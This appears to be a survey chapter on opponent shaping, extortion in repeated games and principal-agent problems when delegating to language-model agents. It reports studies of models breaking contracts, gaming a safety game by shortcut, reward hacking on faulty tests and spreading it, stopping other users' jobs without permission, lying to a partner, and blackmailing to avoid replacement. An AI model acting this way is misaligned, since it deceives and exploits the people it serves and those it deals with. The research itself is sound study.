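In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, an agent can support cooperation with tit-for-tat, which cooperates first and then copies the other agent's last move. Naive learners rarely discover this strategy. Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*, trained pairs of naive learners that remembered only the previous round. In their version of the game, mutual cooperation gives each agent −1 a round and mutual defection gives −2. The naive learners averaged −1.98 over 50 runs.

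A calculation with the standard payoffs (3, 0, 5 and 1) shows why. Suppose agent 1 cooperates with probability a after agent 2 cooperated and b after agent 2 defected, while agent 2 cooperates with probability q whatever happened before. All three probabilities start at 0.5, so agent 1 doesn't yet respond to agent 2's moves, and agent 2 earns 1.5 more a round by defecting than by cooperating. Agent 1's payoff also rises at a rate of 0.75 as either a or b falls. Both agents therefore learn to defect.

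If a were 0.75 and b were 0.25, agent 2 would gain by cooperating more. But a naive agent 1 has no reason to make a larger than b, because it treats q as fixed.

### Looking one update ahead

The method of Foerster and colleagues, LOLA (short for the paper's title), takes the other agent's next update into account. Let θ₁ and θ₂ be the two policies' parameters and V₁ and V₂ the agents' expected returns. If agent 2 is a naive learner with learning rate η, its next update will be

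Δθ₂ = η ∇θ₂V₂(θ₁, θ₂)

A LOLA agent maximises its return after that update, V₁(θ₁, θ₂ + Δθ₂). If the update is small, this is approximately

V₁(θ₁, θ₂) + (Δθ₂)ᵀ ∇θ₂V₁(θ₁, θ₂)

Agent 1 then takes a gradient step of size δ on this expression, treating ∇θ₂V₁ as a constant:

change in θ₁ = δ [ ∇θ₁V₁ + η (∇θ₂V₁)ᵀ ∇θ₁∇θ₂V₂ ]

The first term is the naive learner's update. In the second, ∇θ₂V₁ measures how much agent 1 would gain from a change in agent 2's policy, and ∇θ₁∇θ₂V₂ measures how agent 1's policy changes the direction in which agent 2 learns. Agent 1 therefore also moves toward policies that lead agent 2 to learn behavior that benefits agent 1.

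In the example, agent 1 gains at a rate of 3.5 as q rises. Raising a strengthens agent 2's incentive to cooperate at a rate of 3, and raising b weakens it at a rate of 4. If η is 0.1, the bracket becomes:

for a: −0.75 + 0.1 × 3.5 × 3 = +0.30

for b: −0.75 − 0.1 × 3.5 × 4 = −2.15

Agent 1 now learns to cooperate after cooperation and defect after defection, which is tit-for-tat. If η were below about 0.07, the second term would be too small to keep a from falling as well.

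Pairs of LOLA agents averaged −1.06 in the experiments and played tit-for-tat 81% of the time, compared with 21% for naive learners. When a LOLA agent played a naive learner, both scored higher than two naive learners would, and the LOLA agent scored higher than its opponent (−1.28 against −1.54). In the Coin Game, about 80% of the coins that LOLA agents picked up were their own colour, while naive learners took coins of either colour.

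LOLA needs the other agent's parameters, rewards and learning rule, which is a lot for a principal to know about a stranger. Foerster and colleagues also tried replacing the parameters with a model fitted to the other agent's observed actions, but the share of own-colour coins then dropped to about 60%. LOLA's second derivatives are noisy when estimated from sampled play. The method also accounts for only one update by the other agent, so it undervalues ways of shaping that agent's learning that take many episodes to work.

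### When both agents look ahead

Two LOLA agents also misjudge each other, because each assumes that the other is a naive learner. Suppose two agents choose amounts x and y, and each gains twice its own amount but loses the square of the total. Naive learners stop when the total reaches 1, and they break even if their amounts are equal. A LOLA agent expects the other agent to cut back in response if it raises its own amount. With a learning rate of 0.1, two LOLA agents that start from equal amounts therefore settle at a total of about 1.31, where each has a net loss of about 0.41.

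Willi, Letcher and colleagues (2022), in *COLA*, call this behaviour "arrogant" and tested whether the mistaken assumption causes it. An obvious correction is to have each agent assume that the other uses LOLA, then that the other assumes this too, and so on, but these calculations can diverge. COLA instead trains two neural networks to output updates f₁ and f₂ that satisfy

f₁ = α ∇θ₁V₁(θ₁, θ₂ + f₂)

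f₂ = α ∇θ₂V₂(θ₁ + f₁, θ₂)

so that each update correctly anticipates the other. Here α is the learning rate.

COLA converged at learning rates where LOLA did not. At a high rate, it was also the only method tested that consistently found the fair split in a simple bargaining game. But in the game with x and y, COLA agents still failed to settle where the total is 1, so mistaken beliefs about the other learner can't fully explain the arrogance. Stable opponent shaping, an earlier correction that *LOQA* (2024) describes as a blend of LOLA and a more stable rule, does guarantee convergence to such points. Both COLA and stable opponent shaping still need the other agent's payoffs and parameters.

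### Learning over whole training runs

Lu, Willi and colleagues (2022), in *Model-Free Opponent Shaping*, removed the need for derivatives and for a model of the other's learning rule. Their method, M-FOS, treats the other agent's training as a game of its own:

1. One step of this outer game is a whole episode of the ordinary game.
2. The shaper's action is to choose the policy it will use in the next episode, and its reward is the return from that episode.
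3. The other agent updates its policy between episodes, by whatever rule it uses.
4. After a run of such steps (100 in the matrix games), an ordinary reinforcement-learning algorithm adjusts the shaper to increase its total reward.

The shaper can therefore learn to give up reward early in the other agent's training to earn more later. This requires a great deal of practice against simulated learners, which must resemble the ones the shaper will meet. A later method, SHAPER, simplifies the design for larger games by using one network whose memory carries over between episodes.

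M-FOS exploited naive learners almost as well as possible. In the prisoner's dilemma, it learned an extortion strategy that the physicists William Press and Freeman Dyson had described in 2012.

### Extortion

An extortioner makes cooperation the other agent's best choice but keeps most of the gain. With the standard payoffs, one such policy cooperates with probability 11/13 after both cooperated, 1/2 after it alone cooperated and 7/26 after it alone defected, and never after both defected. An agent that always cooperates with it earns 1.91 a round, while the extortioner earns 3.73. An agent that always defects ends up with 1, so a learner that maximizes only its own reward will cooperate.

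The main objection to opponent shaping is that a method that teaches others to cooperate can also teach them to accept a bad deal. Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi (2025), in *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents*, showed that language models can also exploit other learners this way. They trained two copies of a small model, Gemma 2 with 2 billion parameters, on repeated games. One copy updated after every episode of 20 rounds. The other, the shaper, saw a running count of past outcomes and updated only after five episodes. In a prisoner's dilemma where a lone defector gets 4, the shaper earned 3.96 a round and its partner 0.10. Two ordinary learners earned 1 each.

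The partner could have scored at least 1 by always defecting, so this outcome depends on a learner that had probably stopped trying defection. A learner that kept exploring should be harder to exploit this badly. The models also chose single-word actions and could not negotiate.

The same method produced a good outcome in a stag hunt. Without a shaper, 90% of pairs of ordinary learners settled on hunting hares, and the average reward was 1.30 per agent. With a shaper, both agents earned about 3.96. The shaper pursued its own reward in both games, but this was also best for its partner only in the stag hunt.

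A regulator that looked only at social welfare, the agents' total reward, could mistake extortion for an improvement. In the prisoner's dilemma, the shaper and its partner together earned about 4.06 a round, twice what two ordinary learners earned, even though the partner was far worse off.

### When two shapers meet

One reply to the objection is that an extortioner will eventually meet another. Two fixed copies of the policy above would end up both defecting permanently. Extortioners that keep learning may do better, because each one's policy makes it worthwhile for the other to cooperate more. Lu and colleagues encouraged this by training M-FOS against naive learners at first and gradually replacing them with other M-FOS agents. The M-FOS agents learned to reciprocate, and they scored higher with each other than LOLA agents do.

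Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, found that agents can learn to cooperate without any special method for shaping each other's learning. Their agents used sequence models, networks that take in the whole history of a game, and played a 100-round prisoner's dilemma. Each agent played half its games against another learner and half against fixed policies drawn at random, without being told which kind it was facing. Cooperation emerged with two different algorithms, one of them a standard actor-critic method. When the researchers removed the fixed policies, or told agents whom they were facing, the agents learned to defect.

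The researchers then traced the cause in three steps. First, they trained an agent only against random fixed policies, and it learned to identify its partner during the game and adapt. Next, they froze this agent and trained a new one against it, and the new one learned extortion. Finally, they trained two such extortioners against each other, and both became more cooperative, first within single games and then across training.

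This is good evidence for the mechanism, but only in the prisoner's dilemma and with small networks. The researchers also controlled how both learners were trained, which the owner of one agent cannot do. They suggest that large language models may already adapt to whoever they interact with, as the mechanism requires, but they didn't test this.

*Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games* (Lee, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents DUOS, a method that finds a learning rule by automated search. After each match, a neural network uses the agent's own record of play to update the agent's policy. When in use, the network has no access to the other agent's policy, rewards or learning rule. The researchers found the rule by simulating many training runs, 40% of them against copies of the agent, 40% against naive learners and 20% against agents that almost always cooperated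 or almost always defected.

By the end of 50 matches of the prisoner's dilemma, a naive learner cooperated in 92.9% of rounds and DUOS in 16.4%. When DUOS played a copy of itself, cooperation reached 99.8%. The researchers then replayed each run against the naive learner with DUOS fixed at its final policy from the first match on. The naive learner cooperated in 14.1% of rounds, so its cooperation in the original runs depended on how DUOS changed its policy over time.

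DUOS also had the highest average reward in a prisoner's dilemma tournament, although it earned less than its opponent in six of eight pairings. In the Coin Game, however, the discovered rule was an ordinary learning rule and came third of five.

Shapers can also do badly against each other. In the same study's game of chicken, M-FOS and SHAPER, which had trained only against naive learners, drove straight against every opponent. DUOS didn't give way to them, so their games mostly ended in crashes. An agent trained only against opponents that are easy to exploit may never have learned when to give way.

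### Aligning advantages

A principal may prefer an agent that reciprocates from the start to one that reaches cooperation through mutual extortion. In *Advantage Alignment Algorithms*, Duque, Aghajohari and colleagues (2024) propose a simple change to ordinary policy-gradient learning that usually produces the first kind of agent. They assume that other agents try to maximise their own returns and choose an action more often the higher the return they expect from it. The shaper can then influence them by changing which actions bring them high returns, without simulating their learning updates.

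In ordinary learning, an action becomes more likely if its advantage is positive, meaning that it leads to a higher return than usual in that state. Advantage Alignment replaces the agent's advantage at step t with

A*ₜ = A¹ₜ + βγ (Σ γᵗ⁻ᵏ A¹ₖ) A²ₜ

where the sum runs over all earlier steps k.

- A¹ₜ is the agent's ordinary advantage. On its own, it gives the naive learner's update.
- The sum in brackets measures how well things have gone for the agent so far, with recent steps counting most because of the discount factor γ.
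- A²ₜ is the other agent's advantage, or how good the current step is for the other side.
- β sets the strength of the whole shaping term.

The added term is positive when the bracket and A²ₜ have the same sign:

| | Action helps the other agent | Action hurts the other agent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Recent steps went well** | More likely | Less likely |
| **Recent steps went badly** | Less likely | More likely |

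Suppose defecting now has an advantage of 1 for the agent and −2 for the other, with β = 1 and γ = 0.9. If the only earlier step had an advantage of 2 for the agent, the bracket is 0.9 × 2 = 1.8 and A* is 1 − 0.9 × 1.8 × 2 = −2.24, so the agent learns not to defect. If that earlier advantage was −2 instead, A* is 4.24 and the agent learns to retaliate. Duque and colleagues prove that, under a condition on how the policies are parameterised, LOLA's extra term also multiplies the two agents' advantages.

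Advantage Alignment produced something close to tit-for-tat in the prisoner's dilemma. It also worked in Commons Harvest, the seven-player apple game, where five copies of the trained agent faced two exploiters. On a scale where random play scores 0 and a trained exploiter scores 1, it scored 1.63 and the best alternative scored 0.94. These scores come from the best of ten training runs. Most of the players were also copies of the same agent, so the scores are weak evidence of how well the method would work for a principal that controls only one player among many.

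With more agents, the method adds up the shaping terms for all the others. *Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping* (Duque, Ciuca and colleagues, 2026) used this version in a simulated economy of companies and investors facing climate risk. The method produced more total wealth than ordinary learners, including those rewarded for sustainable investment. However, the simulation became a clear social dilemma only after the researchers made spending on climate protection 70 times as effective.

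Advantage Alignment may also be hard to reproduce. Lee and colleagues left it out of their tournament because their own runs with the original settings did not match the published results.

### Training language models to reciprocate

The same research group has since applied the method to language models in *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues, 2025), using three two-player games: a prisoner's dilemma with neutral labels for the actions, a game of dividing items whose values both players know, and Trust-and-Split. In Trust-and-Split, each player privately receives rock, paper or scissors. Each coin is worth 10 to the player with the winning hand and 1 to the other. The players exchange messages, and then each proposes how many coins to take. They do best over time if they tell the truth and give all the coins to whoever values them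 more.

Ordinary reinforcement learning made every model they tried greedy in all three games. In Trust-and-Split, the models told the truth about their hands and then asked for all the coins anyway. The researchers then trained Qwen 2.5, a model with 7 billion parameters, using Advantage Alignment. They also had it practise against its own earlier versions. Average rewards per round in Trust-and-Split, over eight training runs, were:

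| Training | Against a copy of itself | Against a greedy agent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Each agent's own reward | 27.5 | 27.5 |
| Sum of both agents' rewards | 49.9 | 17.5 |
| Advantage Alignment | 41.6 | 26.2 |

Advantage Alignment gave up some of the gain from cooperation but lost little to greedy opponents. It wasn't entirely fair, since it earned 44.9 against the agents trained on the sum, while they earned 37.1.

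A harder test is to freeze an agent and train a new one to beat it. A learner trained against the frozen Advantage Alignment agents ended up cooperating, but one trained against GPT-OSS-120B, a much larger OpenAI model running with little reasoning, learned to cheat. It sometimes claimed that scissors beat rock, and the larger model accepted this and asked for fewer coins.

Advantage Alignment needs the other agents' advantages during training, but the finished policy needs only its own observations. The owner of a single agent can therefore train it privately against copies of itself, then release it among unfamiliar agents that will benefit from cooperating with it.

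Training is still unreliable. Two of the eight runs became greedy, and all three runs with another model, Olmo 3, broke down into malformed output.

### Making the agent kinder instead

The owner could also change its agent's reward, most simply to the sum of both agents' payoffs. In the standard prisoner's dilemma, the agent then cooperates even with a defector, because the payoffs sum to 5, compared with 2 if both defect. A selfish partner therefore learns to defect, and the owner gets 0 a round instead of the 1 it would get with a selfish agent. In Trust-and-Split, the equivalent loss was 10 a round, from 27.5 to 17.5.

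Garcia Segura and colleagues met the same problem when they considered giving their shaper the sum of the payoffs. Instead, they raised only its reward for mutual cooperation. All the pairs then cooperated, and the other agent earned 2.86 a round. A principal that wants to help the group can therefore do better by rewarding its agent for joint cooperation than for the total payoff.

Inequity aversion is another way to make kindness conditional. The agent subtracts from its reward a share g of any lead it has over the other agent and a share e of any amount it is behind. Against a cooperator, defecting is worth 5 − 5g, so the agent prefers to cooperate if g is above 0.4. Against a defector, cooperating is worth −5e and defecting is worth 1, so it defects. The owner gives up 2 a round with a partner who would have cooperated regardless, but isn't easy to exploit. However, if e is above 0.5,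 the agent dislikes being behind enough to give up 1 of its owner's money to destroy 3 of a richer rival's.

Another option is to reward an agent for influence, measured by how much its action changes what the others do. This can encourage agents to develop useful signals, but it doesn't distinguish between helping a partner and threatening one, so it also rewards extortion. The owner also loses real earnings whenever its agent gives them up to provoke a reaction that benefits nobody.

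## Delegating work to language-model agents

Someone who asks a language model to fix software or plan a trip usually sees only the finished result, whereas the owner of a trading program can at least see its trades. The model may also have passed parts of the job to other models. The person, or the program that supervises those other models, is therefore a principal that can't observe how hard its agents worked or what they did.

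### The argument for a principal-agent view

Rauba and colleagues argue that delegating to language-model agents creates a principal-agent problem whenever the agents know things the principal doesn't and have different goals. The first condition is easy to meet because each agent works from its own prompt, tools and documents, and a supervising model can't fit everything its agents have read into its context window. The agents' written reasoning may be hidden, or may not reflect how they reached a decision. A supervisor that checked every step would lose the benefit of delegating.

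For the second condition, Rauba and colleagues cite experiments in which models deceived or blackmailed people to avoid being replaced. They interpret such scheming in economic terms. An agent that secretly works against the principal now is a case of hidden action, while one that behaves well only until the principal trusts it is a case of hidden information. The usual remedies are monitoring or payment for results for hidden action, and better screening for hidden information. Rauba and colleagues don't test these remedies on language models, and they admit that it is unclear what a contract with a model would be.

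The main difficulty is that a model whose training has finished responds to a payoff described in a prompt only as far as its earlier training makes it do so. Unlike a reward used in training, the described payoff does not change the model's policy. Immorlica and Talgam-Cohen (2026), in *Teaming Up with AI*, therefore consider models' response to incentives less certain than people's. They add that the companies providing the models have their own interests.

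Belotti, Coniglio and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Effort*, gave 23 models eight tasks that economists use to measure effort, such as adding numbers and counting the zeros in a table. Promising money for correct answers had no detectable effect. But the models had nothing to gain by trying less hard, and their average accuracy was already 90% or more on four tasks. The result shows that a promise of money doesn't make models more capable, but not how they would choose between actions with different payoffs.

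### Paying to warn another agent

Malenfant (2026), in *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models*, tests such a choice with the Dialogue Moral Hazard Game. In the two-agent version:

1. Each agent has a case with several options. It sees what each option is worth, but one of them is unsafe and it doesn't know which.
2. Each agent either answers a question of its own, which earns 0.35, or pays a query cost k, normally 0.10, to learn which option is unsafe in the other agent's case.
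3. An agent that has paid for this information can post an anonymous warning.
4. Each agent chooses an option in its own case. It earns 0.15 for the best safe option, and both earn another 0.50 if both choose correctly.

The unsafe option always has the highest value, but this isn't in the instructions. If both agents query and warn each other, each earns 0.65 − k. If neither does, each earns 0.35. An agent that answers its own question while its partner queries earns 0.50, because it still gets a warning. When k is 0.10, the game is therefore a stag hunt, in which querying is the better choice only if the other agent also queries. When k is between 0.15 and 0.30, the game is a prisoner's dilemma.

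At the normal query cost, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved team success in every episode, Claude Opus 4.8 in 77.8%, Muse Spark 1.1 in 22.2% and Fable 5 in none. The best of fourteen open-weight models reached 27.3%, and eight scored zero. Some failures had causes other than selfishness. Gemma-2-2B, for instance, queried 77.8% of the time but passed on useful information only 9.2% of the time. Sol still queried 98.9% of the time at a query cost of 0.15 and 70% at 0.30, so it often cooperated when it could have earned more by letting its partner query.

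To isolate the incentive, Malenfant scripted the partner so that a query always brought team success and answering one's own question never did. The agent received a share α of the team reward, which is worth 1 to the two agents together. Its payoffs were:

query: 0.15 + α − k

own question: 0.15 + 0.35

A selfish agent should therefore query when α is above 0.35 + k. With a query penalty k of 0.10, it needs more than 45% of the team reward. The pair gains from a query whenever k is below 0.65, so over a wide range of values a query benefits the pair but not the agent that bears the penalty.

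Three models switched close to the predicted boundary across nine query costs. The table shows how often they queried when α was 0.05 below the boundary, on it, and 0.05 above it.

| Model | Below | On the boundary | Above | Average error in the switching point |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0% | 68.9% | 100% | 0.013 |
| Nemotron-3 Ultra | 0% | 2.7% | 99.8% | 0.024 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 14.8% | 100% | 100% | 0.030 |

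Muse and Fable queried most of the time at every setting. Fable did so in 97.9% of the decisions where querying lowered its own payoff, and Opus in 46.3%. Both models answered every question about the payoffs correctly, so they weren't miscalculating. Some of their explanations mentioned the loss and listed keeping the other agent safe as the higher priority.

A principal can't rely on agents to help at a loss in every setting, though it may welcome those that do. In the full game, where Fable's partner was not scripted, Fable queried only 26.7% of the time. Payments are also a poor way to control an agent that ignores its own payoff. Sol and Nemotron are easier to control with payments, because the principal can calculate the share they need.

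### Success by a shortcut

Malenfant also had the models improve their own prompts with GEPA, in which a model reviews its past attempts and their scores, then proposes new instructions. Muse's team success rose from 22.2% to 100%, while its query rate fell from 51.1% to 0.3%. Muse had found that the most valuable option was always unsafe, so each agent took the second-best one. A principal that looked only at team success would have wrongly concluded that its agents had learned to warn each other.

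Malenfant kept the new prompts but changed the rule for which option was unsafe. When the unsafe option no longer depended on value, Muse's success rate fell to 12.5%, compared with 89.1% under its original prompt. When the least valuable option was the unsafe one, it fell to zero, compared with 100% under the original prompt. Opus produced three improved prompts, all of which scored 100% before the rule changed. The one that relied on queries stayed at 100% after the changes, while the two that relied on the shortcut failed as Muse's had.

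Malenfant's remedy, CREDIT, trains on groups of episodes that look identical but have different unsafe options, so no rule based on the visible text can solve them all. A query earns credit only if it leads to a better result than every alternative without a query, in every version of the episode. With CREDIT, Muse and Opus queried, warned and chose correctly almost every time, whichever option was unsafe. Smaller models still often failed to act on the warnings. The method needs a simulator that can replay an episode with a different hidden fact, which few principals have for real work.

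### When the agent chooses the model and the effort

A principal that buys work from an outside agent may not know which model did it. Paying by the token, the unit of text by which providers usually charge, rewards long-windedness, and an agent can also save money by secretly using a cheaper model. Sreenivas and Larson (2026), in *Contracting for LLM Delegation*, instead give the agent a fixed share α of the value of the output. The agent chooses a model and a number of tokens x, and the principal sees only the quality:

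q(x) = M(1 − e^(−κx))

M is the best quality the model can reach, and κ sets how quickly it gets there. If each token costs c, measured in the same units as quality, the agent maximises αq(x) − cx. It keeps adding tokens until the last one earns exactly what it costs, which gives

x = (1/κ) ln(α/τ), where τ = c/(Mκ)

The activation threshold τ is the smallest share at which the agent does any work. Putting this x into the first formula gives a quality of M(1 − τ/α), so the principal keeps

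(1 − α) × M(1 − τ/α)

The principal's payoff is largest when the agent's share is α = √τ. If τ is 0.09, the best share is 0.3. Quality is then 70% of the maximum, and the principal keeps 70% of that, or 49% of the maximum. The agent keeps about 10% of the maximum after paying for its tokens. A principal that ran the model itself would use twice as many tokens and keep about 69%, so hidden effort reduces the combined payoff by roughly 10% of the maximum.

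When the agent can choose between two models, a small change in its share can have a large effect. Suppose a cheap model has a maximum quality of 50 and a threshold of 0.09, and a better, more expensive one has a maximum of 80 and a threshold of 0.16. The agent earns more with the cheap model until its share reaches about 0.512, then switches to the better one.

| Agent's share | Model it uses | Quality | Principal keeps |
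| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.30 | Cheap | 35.0 | 24.5 |
| 0.50 | Cheap | 41.0 | 20.5 |
| 0.52 | Better | 55.4 | 26.6 |
| 0.70 | Better | 61.7 | 18.5 |

The square-root rule gives a share of 0.4 for the better model, but at 0.4 the agent still uses the cheaper one. The principal therefore has to pay just enough to make the agent switch to the better model. If the principal raised the share from 0.3 in small steps, its earnings would fall, and it might give up before reaching the best contract.

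Sreenivas and Larson fitted the quality curve to six small open-weight models on two sets of test questions, MATH and MMLU-Pro. They added to the curve a fixed number of tokens that a model uses before it produces any correct answers. The curves fitted closely. A simple learning algorithm then acted as the agent, choosing models and token budgets by trial and error.

| Cheaper and more expensive model | Questions | Predicted switch | Learned switch |
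| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.2 1B and 3B | MATH | 0.367 | 0.409 |
| DeepSeek R1 1.5B and 7B | MATH | 0.731 | 0.817 |
| Gemma 4 E2B and E4B | MMLU-Pro | 0.339 | 0.286 |
| DeepSeek R1 1.5B and Gemma 4 E4B | MMLU-Pro | 0.410 | 0.409 |

In another pairing, DeepSeek 1.5B could reach 75% on MATH, compared with 50% for Llama 1B, but it needed about 980 tokens before its first correct answers, while Llama needed 134. The theory predicted that DeepSeek would not be worthwhile at any share up to 1, and the algorithm never chose it.

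These tests are better evidence for the mathematics than for how language models respond to contracts. The researchers set the token prices themselves, mostly so that a switch would occur. When a language model rather than the algorithm made the choices, it usually picked the right model but not the right number of tokens. The theory assumes that the principal can measure quality without effort or expense, which is realistic for maths problems with known answers but not for a legal memo.

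### Which arrangements produce cooperation

When agents deal with each other, the principal can choose the rules under which they meet. Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CoopEval*, compared several sets of rules across four social dilemmas, with six language models playing in every combination. They told each model to maximise its own points. The rules were:

- Repetition: the same agents meet again and remember recent rounds.
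- Reputation: agents change partners each round but see a new partner's record. In a fuller version, they also see the records of that partner's earlier partners.
- Mediation: an agent can let a third party with a published plan choose for it. In the prisoner's dilemma, the mediator might cooperate if both agents delegate and defect for an agent that delegates alone. Delegating is then never worse than defecting.
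- Contracts: agents propose payments that depend on what each of them does, vote on the proposals, and then decide whether to accept the winner, which takes effect automatically.

In the table, 0 is the payoff when everyone defects and 1 is the payoff when everyone cooperates. The last column shows the average after 1,000 rounds of simulated selection, in which models that earned more became more common.

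| Rules | All models equally common | After selection |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Fuller reputation | 0.23 | – |
| Reputation | 0.32 | – |
| Repetition | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| Mediation | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Contracts | 0.80 | 1.00 |

In theory, repetition, fuller reputation, mediation and contracts can all sustain full cooperation between rational agents, so the large differences come from how the models used these mechanisms. The models handled reputation especially badly, cooperating less with a partner that had just cooperated with someone else than with one that had no record.

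Selection made outcomes worse without rules and much better with them. Competition between AI providers could therefore favour cooperative agents, provided cooperating is in each agent's own interest. However, the simulation only changed how common the six existing models were, and didn't allow for a new model trained to exploit the others.

How the agents write their agreement also matters. In *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (Wyse, Bustos and colleagues, 2026), pairs of identical models crossed a board of coloured squares. Each move uses up a chip of the square's colour, and each player has chips mostly of one colour, so the players may need to supply chips for some of each other's moves. Without a contract, the models broke an average of 32% of their promises to supply chips, from 1% for Haiku 4.5 to 94% for Qwen-3-30B.

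On boards where each player needed the other, both finished 61% of the time without a contract. This rose to 79% when software carried out the agreed payments, but fell to 46% when the contract was the negotiation in ordinary language, which a judge model interpreted before each move. Both kinds of contract covered about 2.6 squares per game, although the players needed help with four. Players with a contract in ordinary language were more likely to treat it as sufficient and proposed only 1.4 further deals per game, compared with 3.0.

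When one player could finish alone, software-enforced contracts raised the weaker player's average reward by 68% but didn't significantly change the stronger player's. The stronger player's owner would therefore have had little reason to pay for contracting. Most models played each board only once, and the study used older and smaller models, so the exact percentage is uncertain.

### Contracts without enforcement

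In both of those studies, the contract took effect automatically. Sajja, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language*, tested what happens when nobody enforces the contract. In their simulation, ContractSim, a customer and a supplier agree on prices, payments and deliveries, then carry out the deal over eleven weeks. The researchers told each model to maximise its own utility and paired it with a program that kept to the contract until the model broke it.

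Claude Opus 5, Gemini 3.6 Flash and GPT-5.6 Sol broke contracts with this cooperative partner in 16% to 90% of games. Sol was the worst customer, usually withholding the last payment after receiving all the goods. This raised its average utility to about 6% above an honest customer's. Among suppliers, Opus broke the most contracts, at 42%. In one game, it delivered as agreed until the remaining payments no longer covered the cost of its ingredients, then stopped.

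Breaches stayed about as common when the contracts were easier to keep, so difficulty doesn't explain them. A preliminary analysis of the models' reasoning classed 94% of the customers' breaches as deliberate, but only 56% of the suppliers'. The models were also weak negotiators when prices and deliveries were unpredictable. Across all conditions, 15% of their agreements left at least one side worse off than it would have been without a deal, and the models didn't add clauses for unexpected events unless prompted.

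Telling the models not to break a contract first, or reminding them that the parties would do business again, reduced breaches to between 3% and 13%. The models then lost most of their advantage as customers. As suppliers, they earned much less than a program that planned carefully and kept its word, so they gave up more than the profits from cheating. Such an instruction also protects the other party at the owner's expense, and an owner who wants the extra profit can leave it out. Having the customer pay a third party in advance would be more reliable, because the customer could no longer withhold the last payment.

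### One agent per user, or one for everyone

Agents that serve different users can also do badly without breaking any promises. Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026), in *Worse Together*, compared teams in which each user had an agent with a single coordinator that served all the users. The users shared a budget of tokens, a queue for merging software changes, a clinic's calendar, or a group order or booking. The results for Claude Opus 5 in the first three settings were:

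| Shared resource | Measure | One coordinator | One agent per user |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Token budget | Share of the best possible value | 64% | 30% |
| Merge queue | Share of the best possible value | 92% | 81% |
| Clinic calendar | Urgent patient booked in time and displaced patient rebooked | 84% | 71% |

In the fourth setting, coordinators met one user's special request, such as ordering only a side dish, about twice as often as teams did. The agents in these teams could message each other. Without messages, token-budget teams reached 7% of the best possible value, but Opus teams at the clinic did better without messages (81%) than with them (70%) in matched episodes. The clinic's shared patient notes already gave the agents a way to exchange information.

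Conflict caused part of the problem. GPT and Qwen agents stopped or shrank other users' jobs without permission about four to seven times per episode, while Opus agents never did. But much of the loss came from agents that did nothing or acted too soon. As token-budget teams grew from four agents to sixteen, the share of Claude Sonnet 5 agents that took any action fell from 66% to 10%. In the group orders, the ordering agent had almost always been sent the special request but had it in view only 47% to 67% of the time.

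The remedies were specific to each problem. A lead agent told to rank jobs by value raised the performance of token-budget teams of four and eight above the coordinator's. Clearer booking instructions raised Opus teams' performance at the clinic from 71% to 95%, also above the coordinator's. For group orders, blocking checkout until the agent had read its messages fixed 73% of failed Opus episodes when they were rerun, compared with 46% when they were rerun without the change.

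A principal should therefore look for missing information and unclear responsibilities before it offers incentives. Paliskara and colleagues wrote the users' requests themselves, so no user could gain by exaggerating. In practice, people who share a coordinator may all claim that their job is urgent. The same problem arises when one assistant learns from several people. Rival firms may also refuse to share a coordinator.

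### Cheating that spreads between agents

Agents can also learn from each other which rules they can break. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave agents programming problems with one faulty test that no correct solution could pass. The instructions forbade writing code just to satisfy the test. An honest agent could either submit correct code that failed the test or report the fault.

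When agents using GPT-5.6 Luna worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams, 33% cheated in the first round, before they had seen anyone else's work. Vaid found that the cause was a sentence given only to the teams, saying that any code that passed the tests the agents could see would be accepted. When single agents received that sentence, 30 of 68 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 team agents who did not receive it. The sentence works like a contract that pays for a measurable result, and many agents followed it instead of the rule.

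Of the agents that saw a teammate's cheat marked as accepted in the team's shared record, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. Having an AI reviewer catch cheats reduced the cheating but didn't stop it. The reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, yet 59 of 172 agents (34%) cheated after seeing one in the record, nearly always marked as rejected. The record may have given agents both a sign that cheating was permitted and code that passed the test, and a rejection removes only the sign of permission. A principal should therefore consider deleting rejected cheats from any record that other agents can read.

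Early warnings from honest agents greatly reduced cheating. With one cheater in the team and no warning, 61 of 80 agents cheated. One warning reduced this to 12, and two warnings reduced it to 2. But if the record already showed the cheat as accepted, 82% of agents cheated despite a warning.

Vaid also built networks of 256 agents in which each agent saw the unlabelled work of six neighbours. The share of agents that cheated rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds, but only to 12% when honest agents posted warnings. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the others.

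Results varied greatly between models. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it saw an accepted cheat. All the tasks were programming problems with one faulty test, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, so the results don't show how often such cheating starts in ordinary use.

The cheating carried over to new problems within the same conversation. Of the agents that had seen an accepted cheat in the first record, 70% cheated on a second problem with an empty record, compared with 32% of those whose first record had been empty. When a new agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rate was 39%, so starting a new agent for each task is a simple precaution.

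## Testing whether the arrangement holds

A scheme that works with the agents its designer trained may fail with other agents, or once the agents find a way around it. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025), in *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, warn that agents that are safe individually are not necessarily safe together, so the principal has to test the whole system. They recommend starting with simulations and moving in stages to tests where a failure could do more harm. Before each test, the principal should write down what result would count as a pass.

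### Retrain against the frozen scheme

When a principal adjusts taxes or bonuses while the agents learn, the scheme and the agents' behavior adapt to each other. The agents may behave well only because of a bonus that the principal has since withdrawn. Researchers can test for this by fixing the scheme in its final form, discarding the agents and training new ones from scratch, as Ivanov and colleagues did in the Coin Game. The test should use several random seeds and preferably a second learning algorithm.

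The scheme fails if the new agents serve the principal much worse than the old ones, or if some runs end in a different equilibrium. The principal should also start some runs with agents that have already learned to defect, to test whether the scheme can create cooperation as well as maintain it.

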